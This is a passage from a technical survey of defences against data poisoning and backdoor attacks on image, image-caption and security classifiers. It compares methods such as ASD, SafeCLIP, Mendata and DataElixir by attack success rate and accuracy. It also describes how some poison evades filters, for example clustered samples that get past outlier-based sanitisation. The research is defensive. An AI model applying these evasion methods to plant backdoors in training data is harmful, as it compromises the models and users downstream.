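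This depends on giving the copy the right amount of training. If it trains for several passes, it also learns the hard pictures, so their losses fall and they stay out of the pool. If the learning rate is too low, it doesn't learn the easy pictures any better, so they fill the pool again. Gao and colleagues update half of the feature layers and the final layer. When they updated all layers at a 1 percent poison rate, the gap between clean and poisoned pictures narrowed and more poisoned pictures entered the pool.

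#### Results and ablations

Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ASD averaged 93.3 percent clean accuracy and 1.1 percent ASR, compared with 94.2 and 99.4 percent without a defence. On unpoisoned data its accuracy was 93.8 percent. On VGGFace2, a set of face photographs, ASR was 0.5 percent and average accuracy was 91.4 percent, the same accuracy as without a defence.

ASD still worked at higher poison rates. Gao and colleagues raised the rate from 1 to 20 percent for BadNets, Blend and WaNet, and ASR stayed between 0.9 and 3.9 percent. For Blend and WaNet, ASR was highest at the lowest poison rate, at 3.9 and 3.6 percent, and the clean-label attack showed the same pattern. This may be because the copy learns a rare trigger less thoroughly in one pass, so the loss on the poisoned pictures falls less.

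Without the meta-split, which is the recovery step, clean accuracy stopped at about 80 percent. Growing the pool too quickly in the first stage made the defence fail, probably because a model trained on so few pictures could not yet rank the others reliably. The middle stage both raised clean accuracy and lowered ASR, which shows that a second stage can sometimes improve accuracy without weakening security. The middle stage gives the model far more labelled pictures, almost all of them clean, and a better model predicts better labels for the pictures outside the pool, including the poisoned ones.

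Gao and colleagues also report a "split rate", which appears to be the share of poisoned pictures that enter the pool. Under the input-aware attack, it peaked at 1.1 percent for ASD and 9.2 percent for DBD, or about 28 and 230 pictures if the attacker poisoned 2,500. ASR was 1.3 percent with ASD and 100 percent with DBD.

#### The seeds

ASD's weakness is that it needs several clean seed pictures per class. With one seed per class instead of ten, ASR was 99.1 percent for Blend and 99.7 percent for WaNet. With five per class, it was between 2.4 and 10.4 percent for the four attacks tested. The choice of seed pictures mattered much less than their number. Over five random choices of ten per class, average ASR was about 2 percent for each attack, with standard deviations below one point.

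Poisoned samples do more harm when they are among the seeds. When four seeds were poisoned, ASR jumped to about 99 percent for two of four attacks. The seeds stay in the pool throughout the first stage, when the pool is small, so the model trains on them repeatedly. Early mistakes then lead to more mistakes, as in T-Core, and wrong guesses for the pictures outside the pool strengthen the backdoor further.

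Four poisoned seeds out of 100 is a lower rate than the 5 percent common in these experiments. A defender who picked 100 seeds at random from a training set with 5 percent poison would get at least four poisoned ones about three-quarters of the time. Someone therefore has to check the seeds or take them from another source. Gao and colleagues found that seeds from a different dataset can also work.

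They also tried to attack the guessing step directly, with a trigger that moves poisoned pictures close to the target class in a trained model's features. The attack succeeded 99.9 percent of the time without a defence and 1.5 percent of the time against ASD. As with DBD, the trigger may have fitted one trained model too closely to work on another.

### Retests with clean-label attacks

Xu and colleagues ran both defences on CIFAR-10 against the eleven attacks they used to test their own method, CGD. Average ASR was 42.7 percent for DBD and 45.7 percent for ASD, far above the figures from the original experiments.

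| Attack | ASR with DBD | ASR with ASD |
|---|---|---|
| CLB (clean-label) | 98.3% | 9.8% |
| SIG (clean-label) | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| CTRL (clean-label) | 57.8% | 89.3% |
| Average of the other eight | 27.0% | 38.1% |

Both defences did worse against clean-label attacks, as expected from the argument about guessed labels. But they also failed against some attacks with wrong labels. BPP succeeded more than 99 percent of the time against either defence, and Blend succeeded every time against DBD. Removing labels should work especially well against GCB, which alters only labels. DBD lowered GCB's ASR to 6.9 percent, but with ASD the ASR was 100 percent.

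Results for a single attack also vary widely. Huang and colleagues measured an ASR below 0.4 percent for DBD against two strengths of the CLB attack. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* reports 91.1 percent for the weaker distortion and 14.9 percent for the stronger. For SIG, it reports 1.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 98.5 percent on an ImageNet subset. Differences in poison rate and settings may explain some of this, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method. Even so, a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot rely on the low figures.

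### Lowering the target label with a poisoned model

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* offers a way to weaken guessed labels that point to the target class. The defender trains two networks. The Victim is the deliberately poisoned filter described earlier, which works much like HARVEY's reference model. The Beneficiary is the model the defender wants to use.

The Victim network trains on all the data for one pass, then only on suspicious samples, those for which its predictions have low entropy. The remaining samples form the credible set. On CIFAR-10, the Beneficiary network trains on the credible set for 100 passes with AttentionMix, which finds the area of an image to which the network responds most strongly and blends it with the same area of another image. In a poisoned image, this area often contains the trigger. For another 100 passes, the Beneficiary also trains on the suspicious images,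 using its own predictions as their labels.

If the Beneficiary already has a weak backdoor, it will give some poisoned pictures the target label and strengthen the backdoor. The method therefore subtracts the Victim's prediction from each guessed label and cuts off any values below zero:

$$y' = \operatorname{clip}\big(\hat y - p_{\text{victim}}(x),\,0,\,1\big).$$

If the Beneficiary guesses the target class for a poisoned picture and the Victim gives that class a probability of 0.7, subtracting that probability lowers the label's weight from 1 to 0.3. For a clean picture, the Victim usually predicts a class other than the Beneficiary's guess. If it gives the guessed class a probability of 0.1, the label keeps a weight of 0.9. The subtraction works even when the target class is the correct answer, so it also addresses clean-label poison. The final version of the method weakens the credible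 set's labels in the same way.

Experiments that added these components one at a time are an unusually clear test of a second stage. Each cell again gives clean accuracy and ASR, in percent.

| Attack | Credible set only | Plus pictures with guessed labels | Plus weakened labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.3 / 0.4 | 93.9 / 1.2 | 94.0 / 0.6 |
| Blend | 92.7 / 1.4 | 94.6 / 1.5 | 94.4 / 0.6 |
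| WaNet | 91.6 / 25.2 | 93.3 / 1.2 | 94.2 / 0.5 |
| Input-aware | 93.1 / 50.0 | 94.3 / 28.8 | 93.9 / 1.1 |
| Clean-label | 93.1 / 2.1 | 94.4 / 3.3 | 94.2 / 1.0 |

Adding the suspicious pictures with guessed labels raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points in every case. ASR rose slightly for three attacks, by 1.2 points at most, and fell by more than 20 points for the other two. The increases in ASR are about as large as the variation between repeated runs of ASD, so they may be partly chance, but the decreases are too large to be explained that way.

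With WaNet and the input-aware attack, enough poison remained in the credible set to create a working backdoor. The suspicious set held more pictures with the same triggers, and the Beneficiary predicted the true class for many of them, so training on them taught it to ignore the trigger. With the input-aware attack, however, the backdoor was strong enough to corrupt many of the predictions, and ASR stayed at 28.8 percent until the Victim's predictions were used to weaken the labels. These results give a defender whose first stage misses a little poison a good reason to use the suspicious set rather than discard it.

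### Splitting without seeds

In *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2025) aim to keep the benefits of ASD's changing split without its clean seeds, which they consider hard to obtain because of privacy concerns and scarce data. Their method, BSD, looks for clean samples both by the meaning of each picture and by its loss.

The split by meaning uses open set recognition, which detects inputs that belong to none of the classes a model was trained on. This can reveal dirty-label poison once the defender has identified the target label. A model trained on the other classes should flag a real picture of the target class as unfamiliar, but not a poisoned picture with the target label, which still shows an object from one of those other classes. In a clean-label attack, every picture with the target label shows the target class, so this test alone is of little use. The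 other split compares losses using an additional model, which Shen and colleagues call altruistic.

They report that BSD beats earlier defences by more than 20 percent in average defence effectiveness rating. In its usual form, this score is

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac12\big(1 + \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}})\big),$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ are the falls in ASR and clean accuracy caused by the defence. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Losing ten points of accuracy costs only 0.05, so a gain of 0.2 would have to come mostly from stopping attacks that other defences let through.

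### Image-caption pairs

CLIP-style models learn from pictures with captions, so a risky sample has no class label to remove. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) presents SafeCLIP, a method that trains on risky pictures and their captions separately and never trains the model to match them.

Such models need the protection because very little poison is enough. According to Yang and colleagues, an attack on one chosen picture can work with 0.0001 percent poison, or one pair in a million, and a backdoor with 0.01 percent. A single pass over the poisoned pairs can be enough, so the defender has to find most of them before ordinary training starts:

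1. Train on pictures and captions separately for five passes, with a contrastive loss like SimCLR's. A cat picture with a caption about a plane moves towards other cats, and its caption moves towards other captions about planes. The method matches each item with its nearest neighbour in a changing pool, so that near-identical poisoned pictures do not simply form their own cluster.
2. Train on all pairs together for one pass, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This links pictures with captions just enough to make the similarity within each pair informative.
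3. Fit two bell curves to these similarities. Pairs that belong to the higher curve with a probability above 0.9 form the safe set.
4. Train on the safe pairs as pairs and on the risky ones separately:

$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}}(D_{\text{safe}}) + L_{\text{unimodal}}(D_{\text{risky}}).$$

After each pass, rank the pairs again and enlarge the safe set by 1 percent of the data.

On a set of one million pairs, the first safe set held 11.4 percent of the data. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would have raised that share to 45.2 percent but made the poison rate about 17 times as high. Enlarging the set slowly worked better. After 64 passes, the safe set held 80 percent of the data, and neither of the two attacks tested ever succeeded.

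Yang and colleagues tested five types of attack on four datasets, with poison rates of 0.05 to 0.15 percent. SafeCLIP lowered ASR to zero in most cases. The worst result was 5 percent for Blend on one dataset, compared with 90.3 percent without a defence. Accuracy, averaged over ten image-recognition tasks, was slightly higher than an undefended model's. SafeCLIP adds about 30 percent to training time.

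The SafeCLIP researchers also switched off separate training on the risky pairs while keeping the rest of the method. The attack on single pictures then succeeded for 2 of 16 targets on each of three datasets, compared with none for full SafeCLIP. These counts are small but consistent across the datasets. Training on the risky pictures and captions separately keeps each poisoned picture apart from its caption, so fewer poisoned pairs enter the safe set as it grows.

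The method works less well at higher poison rates. At 0.1 percent, one of the 16 targeted attacks succeeded on the million-pair set. At 0.5 percent, the warm-up could no longer separate out most of the poison, although a BadNets attack at that rate still failed on a smaller dataset.

An attacker can also poison the unlabelled data by adding a series of pictures that fade gradually from a labelled member of the target class to the picture the attacker wants misclassified. A semi-supervised model may then pass the target label along the series through its own guesses. Yang and colleagues argue that SafeCLIP would catch these pictures, because the most important ones would need captions that do not match them. In DBD or ASD, a mismatched label would only send the pictures to the unlabelled part, where they must be for this attack to work.

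## Second stage: altering unreliable samples before training on them

Discarding labels does little against clean-label poison, so a defender may prefer to keep the label and alter the image. Many clean-label attacks rely on small, carefully calculated changes to the pixels, and further changes can make the attack fail. The difficulty is changing an image enough to stop the attack without making it useless for training.

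### Moving doubtful pictures closer to the trusted ones

Huang and colleagues (not the group behind DBD) built Mendata for this kind of attack. In their tests, the attacker shifts each pixel of a poisoned picture by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, choosing the shifts so that training on the picture moves the model's weights in almost the same direction as training on an attack input with the target label. In the backdoor version, attack inputs carry a patch but the training pictures do not, so searching the training set for the patch would find nothing.

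A detector first selects the reliable part, called the reference data. Every other picture $x_j$ is a candidate for a small change $\delta_j$. A network that learned from ImageNet turns all the pictures into features, and Mendata looks for the changes that minimise

$$W(P_{\text{repaired}}, P_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda \sum_j \lVert \delta_j \rVert^2$$

while keeping every pixel in its valid range. $P_{\text{repaired}}$ and $P_{\text{ref}}$ are the distributions of features in the repaired pictures and the reference data, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large changes.

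$W$ is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, it is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth times the distance it travels:

$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(v,v')\sim\gamma} \lVert v - v' \rVert.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a transport plan, which pairs each bit of earth in $P$ with a place in $Q$. Suppose each picture has one feature, with values 1, 2 and 3 in the reference data and 1, 2 and 6 in the doubtful pictures. The optimal plan moves the 6 to 3 and leaves the rest in place. It carries a third of the earth a distance of 3, so $W = 1$. Moving all three doubtful pictures to the reference average of 2 would not bring $W$ to zero, because $W$ also depends on how the values are spread out.

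Real pictures have hundreds of features, and searching through all the plans would take too long. Mendata uses an equivalent formula:

$$W = \max_h \big[\operatorname{avg} h(\text{repaired}) - \operatorname{avg} h(\text{reference})\big].$$

The function $h$ gives each picture's features a single value, and that value may not change faster than the features themselves. In the example, $h(v) = v$ gives $3 - 2 = 1$, the same answer as before. It also gives the highest value to the picture at 6, the one that has to move. In Mendata, a small neural network serves as $h$, and two steps alternate:

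1. Keep the pictures fixed and train $h$ to make the gap between the two averages as large as possible. A penalty holds the slope of $h$ near 1, since the network could otherwise widen the gap just by multiplying its outputs.
2. Keep $h$ fixed and take the doubtful pictures with the highest values, 5 percent of them on CIFAR-10 and 10 percent on Tiny-ImageNet. Adjust their pixels by one small step that lowers $h$.

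After at most 30 rounds, Mendata doubles every change. The final training set contains the untouched reference data and the repaired pictures, all with their original labels. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero and relied on the limited number of rounds to keep the changes small.

### Noise as a simpler repair

Adding noise is a simpler way to disturb an attacker's calculation, but noise also hides what the picture shows. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, put the noise where the model tolerates it. For each picture, they look for the noise

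$$\epsilon_i = \arg\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \zeta} \; D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big) - \lambda \lVert\epsilon\rVert_2.$$

The first term measures how far the noise shifts the model's predictions, the second rewards strong noise, and $\zeta$ caps the change to any one pixel. Liu and colleagues compute this noise after five passes of training, when the model has learned rough boundaries between the classes but the attack has not yet taken effect. At every training step, the full method also adds fresh random noise, which an attacker can't predict.

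On CIFAR-10 with 1 percent poison, a targeted attack succeeded on 75 percent of 20 poisoned sets without a defence and on none with the full method. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5 to 91.5 percent. When each was used alone at double strength, the calculated noise reduced the success rate to 10 percent, while one type of random noise reduced it to zero with 91.6 percent accuracy. This test therefore gives little reason to calculate the noise. The full method lowered ASR from 83.5 to 21.5 percent against Sleeper Agent, the backdoor attack that Huang and colleagues also used.

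Huang and colleagues compared Mendata with two baselines, Gaussian noise and Friendly Noise without its changing random part. Leaving out that part makes Friendly Noise weaker than the method Liu and colleagues recommend. They applied both kinds of noise only to the doubtful pictures and tuned the strength until clean accuracy was as close as possible to Mendata's, so the comparison is mainly about ASR.

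### Reference sets of five sizes

Their Tiny-ImageNet test used 50 classes with 500 training pictures each. The attacker altered 250 pictures, which is 1 percent of the set but half of the target class. The nearest-neighbour rule selected 50 to 250 reference pictures per class. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent, averaged over 20 poisoned sets. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 61.1 percent and ASR was 81.1 percent.

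| Reference pictures per class | Reference data only | Plus rest with random noise | Plus rest with Friendly Noise | Plus rest repaired by Mendata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.53 / 0.39 | 55.34 / 29.29 | 55.43 / 34.79 | 55.09 / 2.49 |
| 100 | 32.57 / 0.39 | 56.02 / 35.29 | 56.66 / 37.29 | 56.18 / 3.99 |
| 150 | 44.57 / 1.49 | 57.37 / 44.59 | 57.07 / 46.69 | 57.17 / 6.29 |
| 200 | 48.21 / 2.09 | 57.70 / 47.89 | 57.76 / 55.49 | 57.80 / 5.79 |
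| 250 | 52.06 / 6.69 | 58.41 / 52.99 | 58.78 / 55.89 | 58.82 / 7.19 |

All three repairs recover most of the accuracy that reliable-only training loses, but adding noise leaves a working backdoor. The next table shows the accuracy gained over reliable-only training divided by the ASR added. Its last column shows the result of the break-even rule with the figures from the earlier example: a million ordinary pictures a month, $1 per ordinary error and $10,000 per successful attack.

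| Reference pictures per class | Mendata: accuracy gained | Mendata: ASR added | Gain per point of ASR, Mendata | Same, random noise | Same, Friendly Noise | Mendata breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.56 | 2.10 | 12.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 1,260 attempts |
| 100 | 23.61 | 3.60 | 6.6 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 660 attempts |
| 150 | 12.60 | 4.80 | 2.6 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 260 attempts |
| 200 | 9.59 | 3.70 | 2.6 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 260 attempts |
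| 250 | 6.76 | 0.50 | 13.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,350 attempts |

With 250 reference pictures per class, either kind of noise would break even at only 14 attempts a month.

The last Mendata ratio, apparently the best, depends on a half-point difference in ASR. If the true difference were one point, the ratio would be 6.8. The ratio is also good partly because reliable-only training already did badly at that size, with an ASR of 6.7 percent.

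A defender can choose both the size of the reference set and whether to repair the rest, so the comparison should include pairs of different sizes. Mendata with 50 pictures per class had higher accuracy and lower ASR than reliable-only training with 250. Moving from 50 to 250 with Mendata raised accuracy by 3.7 points but also raised ASR by 4.7 points, which is worthwhile only below about 80 attempts a month. At the example's costs, Mendata with 50 pictures per class is the best of the ten combinations of set size with or without Mendata between about 80 and 1,050 attempts a month.

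The small reference set did well even though its poison rate was higher than the whole training set's, at 1.27 percent compared with 1 percent. Judging by the detector's precision, about 32 of its 2,500 pictures were poisoned. All of them were in the target class, where they made up about 32 of the 50 selected pictures. The largest reference set had a slightly lower rate, 0.87 percent, but contained about 109 poisoned pictures. Mendata never alters the reference data, so the number of poisoned pictures may matter more here than the rate.

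The ASR of 0.39 percent also does not show that the small reference set was safe. A harmless model with 28.5 percent accuracy would have an ASR of about 1.5 percent if its errors were spread evenly over the 49 wrong classes. The model probably rarely chose the target class. Most of its 50 training pictures in that class were poisoned, and it had learned little about the other classes either.

### CIFAR-10 and targeted attacks

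The same backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 produced a similar pattern in accuracy but a different one in ASR. The undefended model had 91.9 percent accuracy and an ASR of 89.5 percent.

| Reference pictures per class | Poisoned pictures among them, all classes | Reference data only | Plus rest with random noise | Plus rest repaired by Mendata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 29 | 52.1 / 6.3 | 86.6 / 4.2 | 86.3 / 5.0 |
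| 1,000 | 56 | 66.4 / 4.7 | 86.7 / 6.3 | 86.8 / 5.2 |
| 2,000 | 112 | 77.8 / 4.7 | 88.5 / 25.1 | 88.2 / 5.1 |
| 3,000 | 171 | 84.2 / 4.3 | 89.1 / 30.6 | 89.6 / 5.0 |
| 4,000 | 252 | 89.0 / 13.4 | 90.4 / 39.1 | 90.8 / 8.4 |

Mendata raised ASR by less than one point at the three middle sizes and lowered it at the other two. At 500 pictures per class, ASR fell because the model made fewer ordinary errors. Accuracy rose from 52 to 86 percent, and a harmless model would have an ASR of about 5.3 percent at the lower accuracy and about 1.5 percent at the higher. The part of the ASR that ordinary errors can't explain therefore rose from 1 point to more than 3.

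The fall at 4,000 pictures per class is real. The reference set there contained half of all the poison, enough to teach the model a weak backdoor, and adding the repaired pictures weakened that backdoor. Random noise did as well as Mendata at the smallest size, where Mendata's accuracy was low enough to allow for strong noise. It did much worse from 2,000 pictures per class upwards.

For the targeted attacks, the results are the number of successful attacks out of 20 poisoned sets. On CIFAR-10, no attacks succeeded against any of the three repairs with up to 3,000 reference pictures per class, and three succeeded against each repair with 4,000. Against reliable-only training, one, none, none, one and three attacks succeeded across the same five sizes. Mendata and noise therefore both raised accuracy with no visible loss of security.

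On Tiny-ImageNet, the noise baselines let between 7 and 14 of the 20 attacks succeed, while Mendata let through one, one, none, one and three in the five tests. Reliable-only training let through one in total. At the largest size, Mendata let through three attacks and reliable-only training none, but with only 20 trials that difference could easily be chance.

In these tests, Mendata recovers much of the lost accuracy, and in most of them ASR rises by only a few points. Another set of experiments shows that this can change quickly. Huang and colleagues replaced the detector with a simulated one that picked 30 percent of the clean data at random, plus a chosen amount of poison. This table gives ASR for the backdoor and successes out of 20 for the targeted attack, first for reliable-only training and then with Mendata.

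| Poison rate of the reference set | CIFAR-10, backdoor | Tiny-ImageNet, backdoor | CIFAR-10, targeted | Tiny-ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% → 2.6% | 0.8% → 3.5% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 0.2% | 2.7% → 5.7% | 0.9% → 6.6% | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 |
| 0.5% | 4.2% → 19.8% | 1.7% → 15.8% | 1 → 4 | 1 → 9 |
| 0.7% | 5.7% → 21.8% | 3.2% → 23.1% | 1 → 7 | 2 → 16 |
| 0.9% | 5.0% → 31.9% | 6.4% → 26.4% | 1 → 7 | 2 → 12 |

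Mendata works very well with clean reference data. With 0.9 percent poison, it added 27 points of attack success rate on CIFAR-10 for 16 points of accuracy, and the break-even point drops to about 60 attempts a month. The method only makes the doubtful pictures resemble the reference data, so if the reference data contain the attacker's changes, Mendata is less likely to remove them from the doubtful pictures.

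The amount of poison explains only part of the difference, though. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour reference set with 112 poisoned pictures led to an ASR of 5.1 percent, while a simulated one with about 105 led to 21.8 percent. The nearest-neighbour rule favours typical pictures, so Mendata probably has to alter the rest more to match them. That would disturb the poison more and also explain why accuracy was 3.6 points lower with this set. A varied reference set preserves accuracy but may leave more of the poison effective.

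Huang and colleagues also compared Mendata with defences that change the training itself. On the CIFAR-10 backdoor, Mendata reached 91.3 percent accuracy and 2.8 percent ASR, compared with 87.8 and 12.9 for the full version of Friendly Noise and 79.0 and 17.6 for ASD. But in this comparison Mendata had 4,950 pictures known to be clean, while ASD had 100.

An attacker who knows about Mendata could make smaller changes, so that the poisoned pictures start out closer to the reference data. Halving the limit on pixel changes weakened the defence slightly, but lowering it to a quarter weakened the attack itself. Mendata also removes the faint patterns that some owners hide in their pictures to find out later whether somebody trained a model on them without permission. On CIFAR-100 with clean reference data, a test for such patterns detected the use of marked pictures in 20 of 20 models without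 Mendata and in 4 of 20 with it.

### Regenerating pictures with a diffusion model

Mendata leaves the labels alone, so it is no help against dirty-label poison. Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DATAELIXIR*, repair both picture and label. They use a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. If the defender adds noise to a stop sign with a yellow square and lets the generator clean it up, the sign should come back but the square should not, because the generator learned what ordinary pictures look like. The method, DataElixir, has four stages:

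1. Add noise to every training picture and remove it again in 150 steps. Do this five times in a row and keep the last ten intermediate pictures from each round. A model trained on the poisoned set then labels all 50 versions.
2. Sort the pictures by these labels. If one label dominates and matches the given label, the picture is benign. If one label dominates but differs from the given one, the picture counts as poisoned. If a second label appears five times or more, it is suspicious.
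3. Find the target label. It should stand out because many poisoned and suspicious pictures carry it, and because their new labels scatter over many classes. Pictures with any other given label go back into the set unchanged, which rescues many clean pictures that the second stage flagged.
4. Replace each remaining poisoned picture with one of its cleaned versions, chosen to differ clearly from the original, and give it the new label. For suspicious pictures, train a model on the data cleaned so far. Where it agrees with the majority of the 50 labels, accept that label and train further, then let the model label the rest.

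On CIFAR-10, DataElixir changed the labels of 97.9 percent of the poisoned pictures and 1.3 percent of the clean ones, with a poisoning rate of 10 percent for most attacks. Averaged over eight attacks, clean accuracy was 93.4 percent and the attack success rate was 1.5 percent, compared with 93.1 and 97.4 percent without a defence. On Tiny-ImageNet, averaged over seven attacks, clean accuracy was 65.7 percent and the attack success rate was 0.8 percent, compared with 64.8 and 97.6 percent without a defence. New models trained on the cleaned sets did about as well.

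Zhou and colleagues count a poisoned picture as caught when its label changes. This suits dirty-label poison, but a true clean-label picture already has the correct label, so changing it would be an error. That makes the 92.8 percent they report as caught for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 hard to interpret. The attack success rate was 1.9 percent.

DataElixir includes no comparison model trained with the flagged pictures deleted, so the break-even rule cannot be applied to it. On CIFAR-10, repair may not gain much over deletion, because deleting every picture whose label changed would remove only about 11 percent of the set at this poison rate, and most of those pictures came from the attacker. Repair gains more over deletion when a filter flags many clean pictures or when most of a small class is poisoned.

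DataElixir also needs a suitable diffusion model. With one trained on celebrity faces, ASR on CIFAR-10 still stayed below 1.4 percent, but clean accuracy dropped to between 89.3 and 91.3 percent. A diffusion model trained on data with the same BadNets trigger treated the trigger as a normal part of a picture. ASR was then 99.8 percent, even though DataElixir corrected 85 percent of the attacker's labels. The roughly 700 pictures that kept the wrong label would be enough to explain that. The same diffusion model worked well with other triggers. Later attacks can survive the cleaning even with a sound diffusion model. For example, the attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) kept an ASR between 51 and 82 percent.

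DataElixir is also slow. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) timed it at 15.3 seconds per picture on one powerful graphics processor, with pictures 256 pixels wide. At that speed, processing 50,000 pictures would take almost nine days, though a defender can spread the work over many machines, and smaller pictures should take less time.

Yu and colleagues used DataElixir to clean test inputs for a model that already had a backdoor, so their results don't measure how well it cleans training data. They do illustrate a risk of repairing only what a detector flags. DataElixir leaves inputs unchanged when it does not detect them as poisoned, which preserves accuracy on clean pictures but leaves any missed trigger intact. On a ten-class portion of ImageNet, the Blend attack still succeeded 96.7 percent of the time. A few missed pictures matter less in a training set, because they may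 be too few to teach the model a backdoor.

### Overwriting features in security data

The clearest comparison of repair with deletion comes from computer security. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) studies models that classify network traffic or program files as harmless or malicious. Each sample is a list of numbers, such as connection counts or file size. In a clean-label attack on these models, the attacker hides a trigger in harmless training samples so that malware with the same trigger later passes as harmless.

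The defender clusters the harmless samples using only the features that matter most for the decision, which are 4 of about 1,150 for traffic and 16 of about 2,350 for files. Poisoned samples gather in small clusters because they share the trigger's values. The largest cluster and all the malicious samples form the initial reliable set. The defender trains a model on this set, uses it to compute the loss on the other clusters, and adds the 5 percent with the lowest loss. The defender repeats this until the set holds 80 percent of the clusters.

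The defender then either discards the remaining clusters or patches them. Patching overwrites the most important features of each sample with values drawn at random from the reliable part and leaves the other features unchanged.

The table gives results for tree-based models. F1 combines the share of malicious samples the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless samples the model flags as malicious. All figures are percentages.

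| Data and poison rate | Undefended ASR | Discarding: F1 / FPR / ASR | Patching: F1 / FPR / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 0.1% | 50.7 | 85.9 / 0.21 / 0.0 | 90.6 / 0.08 / 0.0 |
| Traffic, 0.5% | 85.8 | 94.8 / 0.04 / 6.5 | 93.2 / 0.05 / 11.0 |
| Traffic, 1% | 88.5 | 95.4 / 0.04 / 0.2 | 93.4 / 0.03 / 9.8 |
| Traffic, 2% | 85.8 | 87.1 / 0.18 / 0.0 | 92.6 / 0.05 / 9.3 |
| Traffic, 5% | 79.9 | 96.5 / 0.02 / 0.0 | 95.3 / 0.00 / 11.0 |
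| Files, 0.5% | 24.5 | 98.2 / 2.03 / 6.2 | 98.3 / 1.65 / 25.7 |
| Files, 1% | 34.3 | 98.2 / 2.08 / 7.0 | 98.3 / 1.64 / 25.1 |
| Files, 2% | 59.4 | 98.2 / 2.13 / 21.0 | 98.3 / 1.64 / 68.2 |

On traffic data, patching is a reasonable choice in some cases. At 0.1 percent poison, it did better than discarding on every metric except ASR, which was zero with both methods. At 2 percent, it raised F1 by 5.5 points but also raised ASR by 9.3 points. At the other three rates, patching gave lower F1 and higher ASR than discarding, and the false positive rate barely changed.

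For program files, patching lowered the false positive rate by less than half a point and raised ASR by between 18 and 47 points. At two of the three poison rates, the attack succeeded more often with patching than with no defence. This is a poor trade even for security companies, which care a great deal about false alarms. With 1 percent poison, a million harmless files a month and the same costs as before, patching would be worthwhile only if the attacker made no more than two attempts a month.

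Severi and colleagues got worse results against a stealthier attack on program files, where they selected suspicious clusters by how sharply the loss on them fell after the model trained on them. Without a defense, ASR was 3.9, 9.1 and 19.2 percent at poison rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent. Patching the clusters raised it to 19.9, 36.0 and 36.4 percent, while discarding them kept it below 2 percent.

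Patching may have caused part of this. The reliable part includes all the malicious samples, so a patched sample labeled "harmless" can contain feature values taken from malware. Training on such samples would make the model more likely to label samples "harmless" in general, which would lower false positives but also help the attacker. Drawing the values only from harmless samples would be a simple test of this explanation. Severi and colleagues suggest using generative models to produce more realistic patches.

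## Attacks that the first split misses

A first stage can only separate poison that differs from clean data in the way the defender expects. The defender may expect poison to have wrong labels, lie far from other samples, carry a trigger that the model learns quickly, or point to one target class. Each of these expectations fails for some attacks.

### Poison placed close together

The simplest filters delete outliers, samples unlike the rest of the data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed early on that such filters can fail badly. The paper tested five filters: two measured a sample's distance from its class average, one used the loss, one looked for samples that do not fit the main patterns of variation in the data, and one measured the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. The defender deleted the most unusual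 5 percent of each class and trained a linear classifier on the rest.

The attacker wanted to cause errors in general, so the measure of success is test error, not ASR. On Enron, a set of about 4,100 emails labeled as spam or legitimate, poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data raised the error from 3 to 24 percent. On film reviews, the error rose from 12 to 29 percent. In the email test, the filters deleted about 210 samples, but the attacker had added only about 120, so most of the deleted samples must have been clean.

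Poisoned samples that lie close together make each other look normal. Each has near neighbours, and fitting a group reduces the total training loss more than fitting a lone sample, so their individual losses fall too. Filters based on class averages are harder to fool this way, but an attacker can work out their limits and keep the poison inside them. Crowding need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class linear models and a fixed filter of a common type, two distinct samples, each repeated many times, can match the effect of any more varied set of the same size.

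The attacker was unusually well informed and knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. Older attacks that weren't designed to get past the filters failed. The result therefore shows what a capable attacker can do to a simple model, but a defender can't use it to estimate how often this will happen.

A defender could treat crowding as suspicious, as Lin and colleagues do when they flag the more compact cluster in each class. That rule would catch this kind of poison but miss poisoned samples that are spread out. Like low or high training loss, crowding can indicate poisoned data under one attack and clean data under another.

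### Correct labels and no trigger

Targeted clean-label attacks, which aim at one chosen photograph, use no wrong labels that a loss filter could find and no trigger that the model would learn early. In October 2026, Han and colleagues compared several defences against three such attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisoned pictures. Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope targeted models with fixed feature layers, where only the last layer is trained, while Gradient Matching targeted models trained from scratch.

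Their own method, SAGE, scores each picture $x$ by its similarity to the 22 verified pictures, two of them poisoned and two clean from each class:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s(x,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s(x,j)}},$$

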